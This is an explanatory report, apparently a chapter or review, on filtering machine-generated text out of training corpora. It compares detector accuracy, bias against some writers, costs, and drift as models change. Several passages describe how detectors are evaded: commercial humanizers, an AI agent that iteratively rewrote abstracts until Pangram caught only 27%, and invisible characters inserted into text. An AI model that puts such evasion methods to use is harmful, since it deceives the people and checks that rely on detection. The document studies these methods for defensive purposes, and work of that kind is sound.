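With a miss rate of 96%, the filter barely lowers the machine-generated share from its original 35%. Such a rate is possible in practice, since *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors missed more than 96% of machine rewrites after humanization. The developer might not notice the failure, because most of the discarded pages would still be machine-generated (140, compared with 65 human pages).

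Equivalently, filtering multiplies the ratio of machine-generated to human text by e2 / (1 − e1). When the filter discards little human text, this factor is close to the miss rate. To reduce the machine-generated share from 35% to 5%, the filter in the example could miss at most 9.7% of machine-generated text, and to reach 1%, at most 1.9%. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to zero would hardly change these limits.

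The last column of the table connects the formula to the limit on detectors. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that e1 + e2 cannot be less than 1 − TV, which is the earlier rule in a different form. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, the miss rate is at least 79%, so filtering single pages could reduce the machine-generated share from 35% to 30% at best. A developer could catch more machine-generated text if it also discarded more human text. In the example with summaries, deleting every page that ended with a summary would remove 47% of the corpus, and 26% of the rest would still be machine-generated.

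Filtering increases the machine-generated share when e1 + e2 is greater than 1, because the filter then discards a larger share of the human text than of the machine-generated text. This is a realistic risk in languages the detector wasn't designed for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text.

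### Which human text a filter discards

Real detectors discard the human writing that most resembles machine writing, such as formulaic or very predictable prose. If they instead discarded a random 1% of the human pages, the loss would hardly matter, because the developer would just have a slightly smaller corpus. Bakshi and Chakraborty assume something similar to random loss when they analyze how filtering affects repeated training. In their analysis, whether the filter keeps a text depends only on whether a person or a model produced it, not on its content.

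A low average false positive rate can therefore hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose 130 of the 6,500 human pages in the example come from people who write in a particular style. If the filter discards 39 of those pages and 26 of the other 6,370, its overall false positive rate is still 1%. But the group loses 30% of its pages, and its share of the human text falls from 2.0% to 1.4%.

A better detector cannot always prevent this. Garland applies the rule about TV to separate groups of writers and shows that a group's false positive rate is at least the detector's sensitivity minus the TV between that group's writing and machine-generated text. If this TV is 0.67, any detector that catches 97% of machine-generated text will discard at least 30% of the group's writing. The developer could reduce the loss by lowering the detector's sensitivity, but more machine-generated text would remain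 in the corpus.

Detectors also differ in which style of human writing they wrongly flag. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT's release, and on professionally edited versions of them. Editing reduced the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. A developer's choice between these two detectors would therefore determine whether filtering removed more of the edited or the unedited writing.

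Detectors need not be biased against second-language writers, however. Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues that found no evidence of such bias in detectors built specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays. That test is standardized, and its writers and tasks are well understood. A web filter has to handle many more kinds of writing, and its developer usually knows little about who wrote the text.

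A model trained on filtered data sees fewer examples of the discarded styles and may learn them less well. Simpler filters have already caused a similar problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list for C4, a public training corpus, removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Filtering could therefore add to the loss of variety it is meant to prevent.

Developers could check for such losses before using a detector. *AboutMe* (2024) grouped websites by how their owners described themselves on "about" pages and compared how often common quality and language filters would remove each group's pages. The same comparison with a machine-text detector would be most informative on pages crawled before 2022, where nearly every flag is a mistake.

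## How well detectors work on undisguised text

The limits from probability theory don't determine how well real detectors perform. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and others learn from labelled examples. More recently, general-purpose chatbots have become good at detecting machine-generated text when asked who wrote it. All of these methods work best on text that nobody has tried to disguise with a humanizer or other rewriting.

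### Scores from a language model's predictions

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that follows has probability *p*, its surprisal is −ln *p*, which is 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Chatbots mostly produce likely tokens, so a low average surprisal suggests that a machine wrote the text. Researchers often report this average as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average.

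Average surprise also depends on the subject, however. If someone asks a chatbot for a sea shanty about tax law, the result will contain unlikely combinations of words, and a detector that receives only the shanty has no information about the odd request. Binoculars deals with this by using a second model as a reference, as Dingfelder and Riess (2025) explain in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*. Its score is:

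score = [−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ)] / [−(1/n) Σ Σ p(w) ln q(w)]

The text has *n* tokens, and xᵢ is the token at position *i*. At each position, *p* and *q* are the probabilities from the first and second model, and *w* runs through every token that could have appeared there. The top of the fraction is the first model's average surprise at the actual text. The bottom is the second model's average surprise at the tokens that the first model predicts, which shows how much surprise to expect in that context. Some invented numbers show why the division helps:

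| Text | Surprise at the text | Expected surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe by a person | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| Recipe by a chatbot | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Tax shanty by a chatbot | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The shanty looks more human than the person's recipe if judged by surprise alone. But the shanty and the chatbot's recipe have the same score, so a detector that flags scores below 0.9 catches both.

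Binoculars needs no examples of machine writing, so nobody has to retrain it for each new chatbot, but its performance depends on which two language models it uses. Visokay and colleagues tried a Falcon pair and a Qwen pair, and dropped the Qwen pair because its AUROC on English text was only 0.702. With the Falcon pair, Binoculars detected 72.7% of the machine-generated texts in RAID, a test collection that comes largely from 2023 models.

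### Classifiers that learn from examples

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors of a different kind. Their developers train a classifier on many texts of known origin, usually by starting from an existing language model and adjusting it after each batch of examples to make the correct label more likely. Open Pangram, the free version of Pangram, is a modified Llama model with about 3 billion parameters that classifies English texts as human, machine-edited or machine-generated.

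A classifier can learn any difference between its human and machine examples, including accidental ones that come from how the examples were collected. Dingfelder and Riess found such a case in DetectRL, a popular collection of 56,000 texts. In the part generated by an early Claude model, 94.7% of the texts open with "Here is" or a similar chatbot introduction. When the researchers trained a small classifier on this data, these phrases were among the strongest influences on its output. Adding one to the start of a human text therefore made the classifier more likely to flag it as machine-generated. Publishers usually delete these introductions, so a classifier that relies on them could do well on the benchmark and badly on the web.

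Retraining a classifier on human texts that it mistook for machine-generated ones is a good way to correct such habits. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who founded Pangram, described the procedure in a 2024 technical report. They train a first version of the classifier, run it on a large collection of human writing and pick out the texts it wrongly flags. They have a language model write a counterpart to each one on the same subject, then train the classifier again on these pairs. Since the texts in each pair share a subject, the classifier has to learn from differences in how they are written.

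### Asking a chatbot who wrote the text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested the simplest method, which is to give a general model one document and a fixed set of instructions, with no web search or example texts. The model must judge the wording and the ideas (what the author decided to say) separately. It has to list and quote the features that point to a person or a machine, weigh them, and estimate the machine's share of each from 0 to 1. The researchers counted 0.5 or more as machine-generated.

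The detailed instructions mostly helped OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judge where a document's ideas came from. On about 5,500 documents, its accuracy on ideas rose from 85% with a bare question to 97% with the full instructions, and its false positive rate fell from 22.9% to 2.2%. Its accuracy on wording rose from 88.3% to 89.8%.

For the main test, Desai and colleagues combined 24 public datasets of peer reviews, essays, news, fiction, web pages and other writing. They ran ten general models on all 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-generated texts. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none, a difference too small to rank them. Even a detector that makes no mistakes on 9,687 texts could wrongly flag up to about 0.03% of human texts in the long run.

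To see how this ability has developed, the researchers gave 860 of the documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. The documents covered all four combinations of human or machine wording with human or machine ideas. Each combination counted equally, so a model that always gave the same answer would get both verdicts right in 25% of cases.

| Model | Released | Wording correct | Both verdicts correct |
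|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 91% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | October 2026 | 83% | 63% |

In 2024, asking a leading chatbot whether a text was machine-generated was hardly better than guessing, so researchers who dismissed the method were right about the models they had. Accuracy correlates strongly with general capability (0.94 across 61 models), so it will probably keep rising for the harder cases as models improve.

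One co-author, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram, and another works for Google DeepMind. Both companies supported the research. The main result does little to promote Pangram, since it shows general models matching the company's product at a lower price. Desai and colleagues also cite a September 2026 evaluation by Vals AI, a benchmarking company, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

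The models may also have seen these public datasets during training, so the researchers tested two models on 200 stories that people had published or AI had generated after both models' training data ended. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the wording correctly for 98.7% of these newer stories, compared with 99.2% of the older fiction, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 96.5%, compared with 98.1%. Memorization therefore seems to explain little of their accuracy.

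The models could also have relied on dates, because a text that mentions only 2015 seems to predate chatbots. Changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four verdicts on wording or ideas from each of the three leading models tested, no more than changed when the same test was run twice. But Opus 5.5 sometimes cites an old date as evidence. When it did so for a text in which a model had worded a person's ideas, its accuracy on wording fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. A chatbot's rewrite of an old news article could therefore be unusually hard to detect.

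The same method can sometimes identify which company's model wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for 35% of texts from eight other developers' models. It identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. A developer could use this method to learn that a website's text probably came from a GPT model, but not which recent version.

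Opus 5.5 also identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 conference. This ability could in principle help a company check whether a worker wrote an answer, but it depends on how much the worker has published online. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people whose names it rated as completely unfamiliar.

### The dispute over machine-edited text

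Detectors look much less accurate on text that a person wrote and a model revised, partly because researchers disagree about how to label such text. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as having machine wording, however little the model changed. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold.

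By the stricter definition, the three leading models that the researchers ran on the full collection correctly labelled 81% to 83% of documents with a person's ideas and a model's wording. Not all of the errors would matter to a developer, since some of the mislabelled documents are human essays with a few corrections. The researchers left Pangram out of this comparison because it uses a different definition, so many of its intended answers would have counted as errors.

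Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, collected more realistic examples. They had 99 people write in an editor where they could ask a model to continue or revise a passage, and then accept or reject the result. The editor recorded every change, so the researchers know where each token came from. This allows a definition with an explicit threshold:

machine share = tokens from the model / all tokens

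A text counts as machine-generated if the share of its tokens written by a model reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a model wrote six sentences of a 20-sentence article, and those six contain 30% of the article's tokens. The article is machine-generated under a 20% threshold but human-written under a 50% threshold. A detector that judges each sentence should flag only the six that the model wrote.

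Dycke and colleagues also describe rules that depend on what a model is asked to do, such as allowing it to correct grammar but not to write the argument. Another approach is to check whether a passage resembles known human writing, regardless of who or what produced it. That may suit a developer who is mainly worried about losing variety, because a passage that a model copied word for word from an old book still has a human's wording.

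Detectors disagree most on these mixed texts. Visokay and colleagues found in the same collection that Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which a model had written more than three-quarters of the tokens. Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 4 flagged a quarter or more of the documents in which the model had written less than a quarter. Neither result suits a developer who wants to remove chatbot articles but keep corrected human ones. Before choosing a detector, the developer should decide how much editing is acceptable and test detectors on texts whose writing history was recorded.

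### Human wording of a model's ideas

A person can also take ideas from a chatbot and put them in their own words. A detector that looks only at wording should classify the text as human-written, which is correct as far as the wording goes. This matters for feedback data, where a company may be paying for a worker's judgement as much as for their prose.

The test collection of Desai and colleagues includes 50 stories that people wrote from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that the ideas came from a machine in 98% of them. Among the other leading models, the rate was 72% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 62% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. IdeaLens, a classifier trained for this purpose, scored 68%. Among other evidence, models cite overtly stated themes and morals as signs of a machine, and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of a person.

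All 50 examples are short fiction, so they provide little evidence about a worker's two-sentence explanation of why one chatbot answer is better than another. Such an explanation may contain too few ideas to judge.

### Short pages, messy pages and other languages

Short texts are a problem for most detectors. Open Pangram requires at least 50 words, and the documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751. But more text does not always reduce mistakes. On English-only web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found opposite patterns for their two detectors:

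| Length of the page's main text | Wrongly flagged by Open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Binoculars improves with length because it averages over more tokens. Open Pangram does worst on the longest pages, perhaps because they contain more of the template text that seems to make it flag text. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of old pages in English and another language, while Binoculars flagged 2.8%.

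The detectors also make mistakes on different kinds of sites. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of the sampled pages from the most prominent sites, mostly large web platforms such as WordPress.org and Yahoo, and 2.7% of those from the least prominent. It flagged 2.2% of .edu pages and 5.2% of .com pages, whereas Binoculars flagged 4.9% of .edu pages and 3.0% of .com pages.

Messy text affects general models too. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 of the supposedly human documents before calculating the models' false positive rates. These included all non-English text, spam that looked machine-translated, and old web snippets with machine-written summaries attached. Comparing the rates with and without these documents suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 5% of them and Gemini 4 Carbon about 2%. Many of those flags could be correct, which is why the researchers excluded the documents. A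 raw crawl contains many such documents, and a developer cannot exclude them all.

For languages other than English, the main problem is missed machine text. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on texts in eight other languages, using output from 2023 models:

| Detector | Share of machine-generated texts caught |
|---|---|
| Small RoBERTa classifier | 0.5% |
| Binoculars with Falcon models | 15.1% |
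| Binoculars with Qwen models | 27.6% |
| Open Pangram | 36.3% |
| Pangram 4 | 70.8% |

Pangram 4's better result shows that the machine texts were recognizable, so the test itself does not explain the other detectors' low scores. But 71% is still low for a filter, and the eight languages are a small part of the web. More than half of the non-English pages in the researchers' Common Crawl sample were in languages that the validation data did not cover, so nobody knows how much a filter would miss in those languages.

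### What filtering a corpus would cost

Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents at OpenAI's standard prices. Pangram 4.1, which charges five cents per 100 words, costs $376. For a billion documents of the same average length, GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $27 million and Pangram 4.1 would cost $376 million.

A large corpus can start with several times as many pages. The developers of Olmo 3 had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates. Scoring all of them would cost about $260 million with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.6 billion with Pangram, assuming similar lengths and no discounts. But discounts can be large. The researchers paid $12.52 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol by using OpenAI's cheaper service for jobs that can wait.

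| Detector | Fully machine-generated texts caught | English human texts wrongly flagged | Cost per billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | $376 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | $93 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | $27 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% | About $2 million |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, comes fairly close to GPT-6.1 Sol at detecting fully machine-generated text, but it wrongly flags about 20 times as many human texts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs about the same as DeepSeek's model but does worse, wrongly flagging 18% of the human documents in the full collection as machine-written.

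Small open classifiers are far cheaper because developers can run them on their own hardware. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts per second and Binoculars processed 10.6. At those speeds, a billion pages would take Open Pangram about 9,200 hours and Binoculars about 26,200. Assuming hardware costs $10 an hour, that would come to about $92,000 for Open Pangram and $262,000 for Binoculars.

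The saving comes with a loss of accuracy. Open Pangram caught 72% of the machine-generated texts in RAID, and the overlap between its results and Pangram 4's implies that Pangram 4, the commercial detector, caught about 87%. The difference in false positives is much larger. On pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, while Pangram 4 wrongly flagged 0.01% of pages of all kinds. At those rates, a developer filtering 650 million human-written pages would discard about 29 million with Open Pangram and about 65,000 with Pangram 4.

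Some open classifiers do better on benchmarks. ProseLens, from the University of Maryland, caught 93.9% of the fully machine-generated texts in Desai and colleagues' collection and wrongly flagged only 0.03% of the English human-written ones. It caught just 46% of machine-edited texts, compared with more than 80% for the leading general models, but that may matter little to a developer who wants to keep edited human writing anyway. The university's researchers helped to assemble some of the test data, so a trial on ordinary web pages would be more convincing.

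A developer could also combine the methods, scoring every page with a cheap classifier and sending only the flagged ones to a better detector. If Open Pangram flagged 300 million of a billion pages, checking those with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $8 million. The second check would clear many human pages that were wrongly flagged, but it could not find machine-generated pages that the first detector missed. On RAID, for example, Open Pangram and Pangram 4 together would catch 69% of machine-generated text, less than either catches alone.

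### From a benchmark to a raw crawl

A benchmark shows whether a detector can separate particular human texts from particular machine texts. It is useful for ruling out weak detectors and for comparing good ones on the same material. It predicts performance on a web crawl only to the extent that the crawl resembles the benchmark.

Even Desai and colleagues' large collection bears only a limited resemblance to the web. Datasets consisting entirely of peer reviews supply about 24% of its documents. Datasets consisting entirely of web pages supply about 8%, and most of those pages are in languages other than English. On the web, product listings, directories and pages made largely of menus and templates are much more common than conference reviews.

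Even a varied benchmark can overstate a detector's performance if it includes texts from the same source as the detector's training data. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 89.9% of fully machine-generated English texts across their test collections. The rate fell to 72.5% when they removed the collection whose training portion the developers had used to build the detector.

Pangram 4's low false-positive rate on the pages from before 2022 is stronger evidence for using it as a web filter than its perfect score on Desai and colleagues' human texts.

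There is no equivalent collection of recent web pages known to be machine-generated, and detectors' sensitivity may be much lower outside the benchmarks. The statistical model that Visokay and colleagues fitted to their crawl data suggests that Binoculars flags machine-generated web pages about as rarely as human-written ones, although it caught 73% of the machine texts in RAID. That estimate depends heavily on Open Pangram's flags, and it is hard to reconcile with He and Govindan's success in using Binoculars to classify whole sites. Still, it is a reason not to apply the RAID figure to single pages.

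The better detectors also disagree more on new web text than their benchmark scores suggest. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news and opinion articles from November 10 and 11, 2026. Pangram 4.1 labelled 188 of them machine-generated and 812 human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78% of the articles that Pangram labelled machine-generated and 0.5% of those it labelled human. Nobody knows the true origin of these articles, so either detector could be wrong where they disagree.

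In the earlier example of a collection that is 35% machine-generated, a filter that catches 97% of the machine-generated pages would reduce that share to under 2%, while one that catches 78% would reduce it only to about 11%.

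## How detectors fare when text is rewritten or models change

A detector that works well on undisguised text can fail for two reasons. Someone may disguise machine-generated text, usually with a humanizer. Or the text may drift away from what the detector was trained on, because new models write differently from old ones and people's writing habits change. Publishers will disguise their pages only if they have a reason to, but drift can affect a whole crawl without anyone intending it.

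### Who disguises text, and from whom

Publishers who humanize their pages mostly want to get them past search engines or editors, and AI developers' crawlers then collect those pages. *DAMAGE* (2025), a study by Pangram's own researchers, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. Some of these tools are advertised to search marketers, who may generate hundreds of blog posts and want to hide this from search engines. Masrour (2025), in *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers*, also lists students as frequent users, but most student essays never reach the open web, so the marketers probably matter more for a pretraining corpus.

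Academic papers are another route into training data, since many corpora include them. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to one track in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Such screening gives researchers a strong reason to hide a model's wording. People who post on social media may soon have one too, because Pangram (2026) offers a browser extension that labels posts on Twitter, LinkedIn and Substack.

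Unlike all of these people, paid workers have to get their answers past the same company that will train on them.

### Humanizers against detectors

The worst result for detectors comes from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the source of the 96% miss rate in the earlier filtering example. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts, then ran the new versions through two detectors, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. Pangram missed 14% to 19% of them and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After a humanizer called Undetectable AI rewrote the new versions, both detectors missed at least 96%.

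In the same study, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When the model had only improved the prose of an abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the results from that period and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions asked for a rewrite, so these edits went further than correcting grammar. A developer who filtered such a collection with either detector would delete much of the edited human writing and keep nearly all of the disguised machine writing.

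But the study tested only one humanizer, Undetectable AI, and the results for that product vary a lot. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyzes a public leaderboard for which 11 commercial humanizers rewrote 33 machine-written texts in October 2026 and seven commercial detectors scored the output. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human. Nine of the other tools averaged 60% or more, and the most successful reached 96%. The abstract study's very different result for Undetectable AI may be due to the product's settings or the type of text. Pangram has also replaced version 3.2 since then, so some of the detectors may have become better at detecting humanized text.

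Miss rates on humanized text vary as much by detector as by humanizer. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of a University of Chicago test, reports that GPTZero missed about half or more of the text in most genres after a humanizer called StealthGPT rewrote it, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low. A miss rate therefore means little without the name and date of both the detector and the humanizer.

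In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light paraphrasing by a small language model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, apparently because the second model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting lowered the scores, but mostly into the uncertain middle of the scale. On one of the two collections tested, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857, so the rewritten texts usually scored higher than human ones even when they scored too low to be flagged. A developer could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but would also discard more human text.

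Humanized pages may also be worse training material than the chatbot text they started from. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages stayed intact after rewriting. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one such item in 35% to 65% of the documents that had any. Many of the changes were to the wording of quoted passages, most of which were sample phrases, terms or questions, not statements by real people. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. In one case, advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before.

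### Detectors retrained on humanized text

A detector company can buy access to popular humanizers, run machine-generated text through them and retrain its detector on the output. In *DAMAGE*, a detector trained this way also caught text from humanizers absent from its training data. It also remained effective against a rewriting model that the researchers had trained specifically to evade it.

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, got a less encouraging result. They had an AI agent adapt its rewriting of scientific abstracts to evade Pangram, whose detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They could not retrain Pangram, so in later rounds they retrained their own classifier on the disguised texts and let the agent try again. The agent needed more attempts as the rounds went on but succeeded every time. In the third and last round, the classifier caught 49% of its texts.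 The two studies may disagree because a 2026 coding agent is better at evading detection than the rewriting model of early 2025, or because Pangram's researchers started with a better detector.

Pangram's own announcements also suggest that the benefit of retraining wears off. In January 2025, according to Masrour, its new version caught more than 90% of high-quality humanized text. In May 2026, Pangram announced that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2, so 3.2 had caught at most half of them. The company probably used different test texts each time, but such a drop is hard to explain unless humanizers had improved.

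Pangram reports that Pangram 4, its next major version, catches 98.83% of the machine text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. That is a good result against tools already in use. Going by the earlier versions, Pangram 4 could catch a much smaller share of the text from humanizers released in 2027.

### The same alterations in human text

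Most tests of whether altered text evades detectors change only the machine-generated texts and compare them with untouched human ones. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied the same alterations to both. They set each of nine open detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human texts from RAID, then inserted invisible characters, which change the tokens a detector receives but not what a reader sees. Binoculars then flagged 62% of the human texts, and a simpler detector based on predictability flagged 98%. On a different collection, the simpler detector flagged all 1,440 human texts. Two classifiers trained on labelled examples stopped flagging any texts, human or machine-generated.

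Altering only the machine text would have made the simpler detector seem to improve, raising its AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996. With the human text altered as well, its AUROC was 0.576, not much better than guessing.

This matters for a web crawl because formatting and editing software alter human text all the time. A developer can undo these particular changes by stripping invisible characters before scoring a page. In the test, this brought the simpler detector's false positive rate back down from 98% to 1%, and all nine detectors performed about as well as they did on clean text.

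Cleaning cannot reverse changes to the words themselves. In the word-level test, Binoculars caught 30% of machine-generated texts, down from 74%, while its false positives barely rose. The two classifiers lost less, but they had caught only about a quarter of the texts to begin with.

Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts after a paraphrasing model rewrote them. These flags are mistakes only if the developer wants to keep machine-edited text.

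### What detectors recognize

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave the base and assistant versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the opening sentences of human-written passages and ran commercial detectors on only the continuations. GPTZero gave the base model's text an average probability of 96.7% of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the assistant version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. The researchers found similar gaps with another model, Qwen3-8B, and with machine-written opening sentences.

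A program wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors seem to recognize the style that models acquire in later training more than machine origin. This fits the suggestion that feedback data makes chatbots' writing less like ordinary human writing and so easier to detect. Shill and Nandi similarly found that Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but did worse than guessing on text from MPT, an older base model, with an AUROC of 0.430. That gap between models was three times as large as the drop from the most harmful alteration they tested on Binoculars.

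This is a limited problem for filtering today's web, because most people who generate pages presumably use a chatbot. It would grow if developers taught their assistants to write less like assistants, which readers might well prefer. Detectors could then lose much of the signal they rely on without anyone trying to evade them. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some idea of the possible effect. After researchers trained models to match individual authors' styles, Pangram detected only 3% of the output.

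### New models

Nakajima and Mizuno measured how detectors perform when new models arrive. They had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. The models ranged from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the most recent. They then trained classifiers on different selections of the rewrites and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

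A classifier trained on the same version it had to detect caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. When the researchers trained it only on a model developer's earlier versions, as a detector company has to do on the day of a release, it still caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions they could test. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%. Detection was above 99% for the version before Muse-Glimmer, so there was no sign of the coming drop.

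Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. The researchers compared how often two versions used each word with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

Here P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of the word *w* in the two versions' rewrites, and M(w) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if both versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The larger the divergence, the worse a classifier trained on one version did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. A detector company could calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's text within hours of the model's release, and so learn whether its detector needs urgent attention.

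This drift comes in jumps, which may be why some researchers see little of it. *LLMTrace* (2025) found no sign that newer models were harder to detect. It warns against taking this as good news about newer models, because the oldest models it tested were small ones that the detector's training data hardly covered. Nakajima and Mizuno also found no clear relation between a model's release date and how often Pangram 3.3.2 missed its text. The detector missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

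General chatbots used as detectors may do better. Desai and colleagues found that they were almost as accurate on newer stories. The chatbots' verdicts matched Pangram 4.1's on 93% to 98% of the 1,000 news articles from November 2026, although one model flagged about 5% of those that Pangram labelled human. These results don't rule out a sudden failure like the one with Muse-Glimmer, because a few sets of texts may not include any from a model whose vocabulary has changed that much.

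New models can also defeat detectors that measure predictability, such as Binoculars. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rewrite 38 passages from US government agencies in a stereotyped chatbot style. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37, so it tended to rate the rewrites as more human than the originals. The sample is small, and the researchers do not know why this happened.

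### Changes in human writing

Human writing also changes over time, and this is harder to correct for because since 2022 nobody can assume that people wrote the web text they collect. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by treating 2010 as the year chatbots appeared. They trained a classifier on sentences from that year's scientific abstracts and tested it on human-written sentences from later years. Its false positive rate rose from 14% for 2010 to 27% for 2020. A widely used method for estimating the machine-generated share of a collection gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was close to zero in both years.

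These tests used single sentences and fairly small classifiers, so a web filter judging whole pages should make fewer mistakes. When the researchers estimated AI use in abstracts from 2025, Pangram's result was close to the one from their most drift-resistant method, while their ordinary classifiers gave an increase more than three times as large. Still, in studies of the web, changes in how people write could look like growth in machine-generated text. Visokay and colleagues correct for such a shift, but they have to assume it is the same for every kind of site within a language group.

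### Retraining and rescanning

A detector company cannot collect examples from a new model until the model exists. It then has to generate labelled texts, retrain, check that false positives have not risen, and release the update. When GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts the model wrote. Pangram reported 99.5% at about the same time, and the researchers suggest that text length or the instructions given to the model could explain the difference. But on May 13, about ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in the preceding weeks, and released an update that corrected much of the problem.

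A teacher grading an essay or a company paying survey respondents cannot wait ten weeks for a newer detector. They have to use whatever detector exists that day, and the writer may have already tried the text on it. A developer building a pretraining corpus can store a page crawled in March and scan it before training with a detector from May or November. The publisher could not have tested the page against that detector before posting it. A company that buys feedback data has to pay its workers promptly, but it can rescan their answers before training on them.

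A later detector is not always better for older text, however. Classifiers that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on any of three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the classifier for the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier one's rewrites in 41 cases. A crawl from 2026 contains pages from every year since 2022, so a developer needs to cover old models as well as new ones. The researchers compared several ways of doing this:

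| Method | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 classifiers, one per version; a flag from any of them counts | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23, with stricter thresholds | About 1% | About 17% |
| One classifier trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

False flags accumulate in the first row because each classifier adds some. If the 23 classifiers made mistakes independently, they would together flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, of human abstracts. The actual figure is lower because they often flag the same abstracts.

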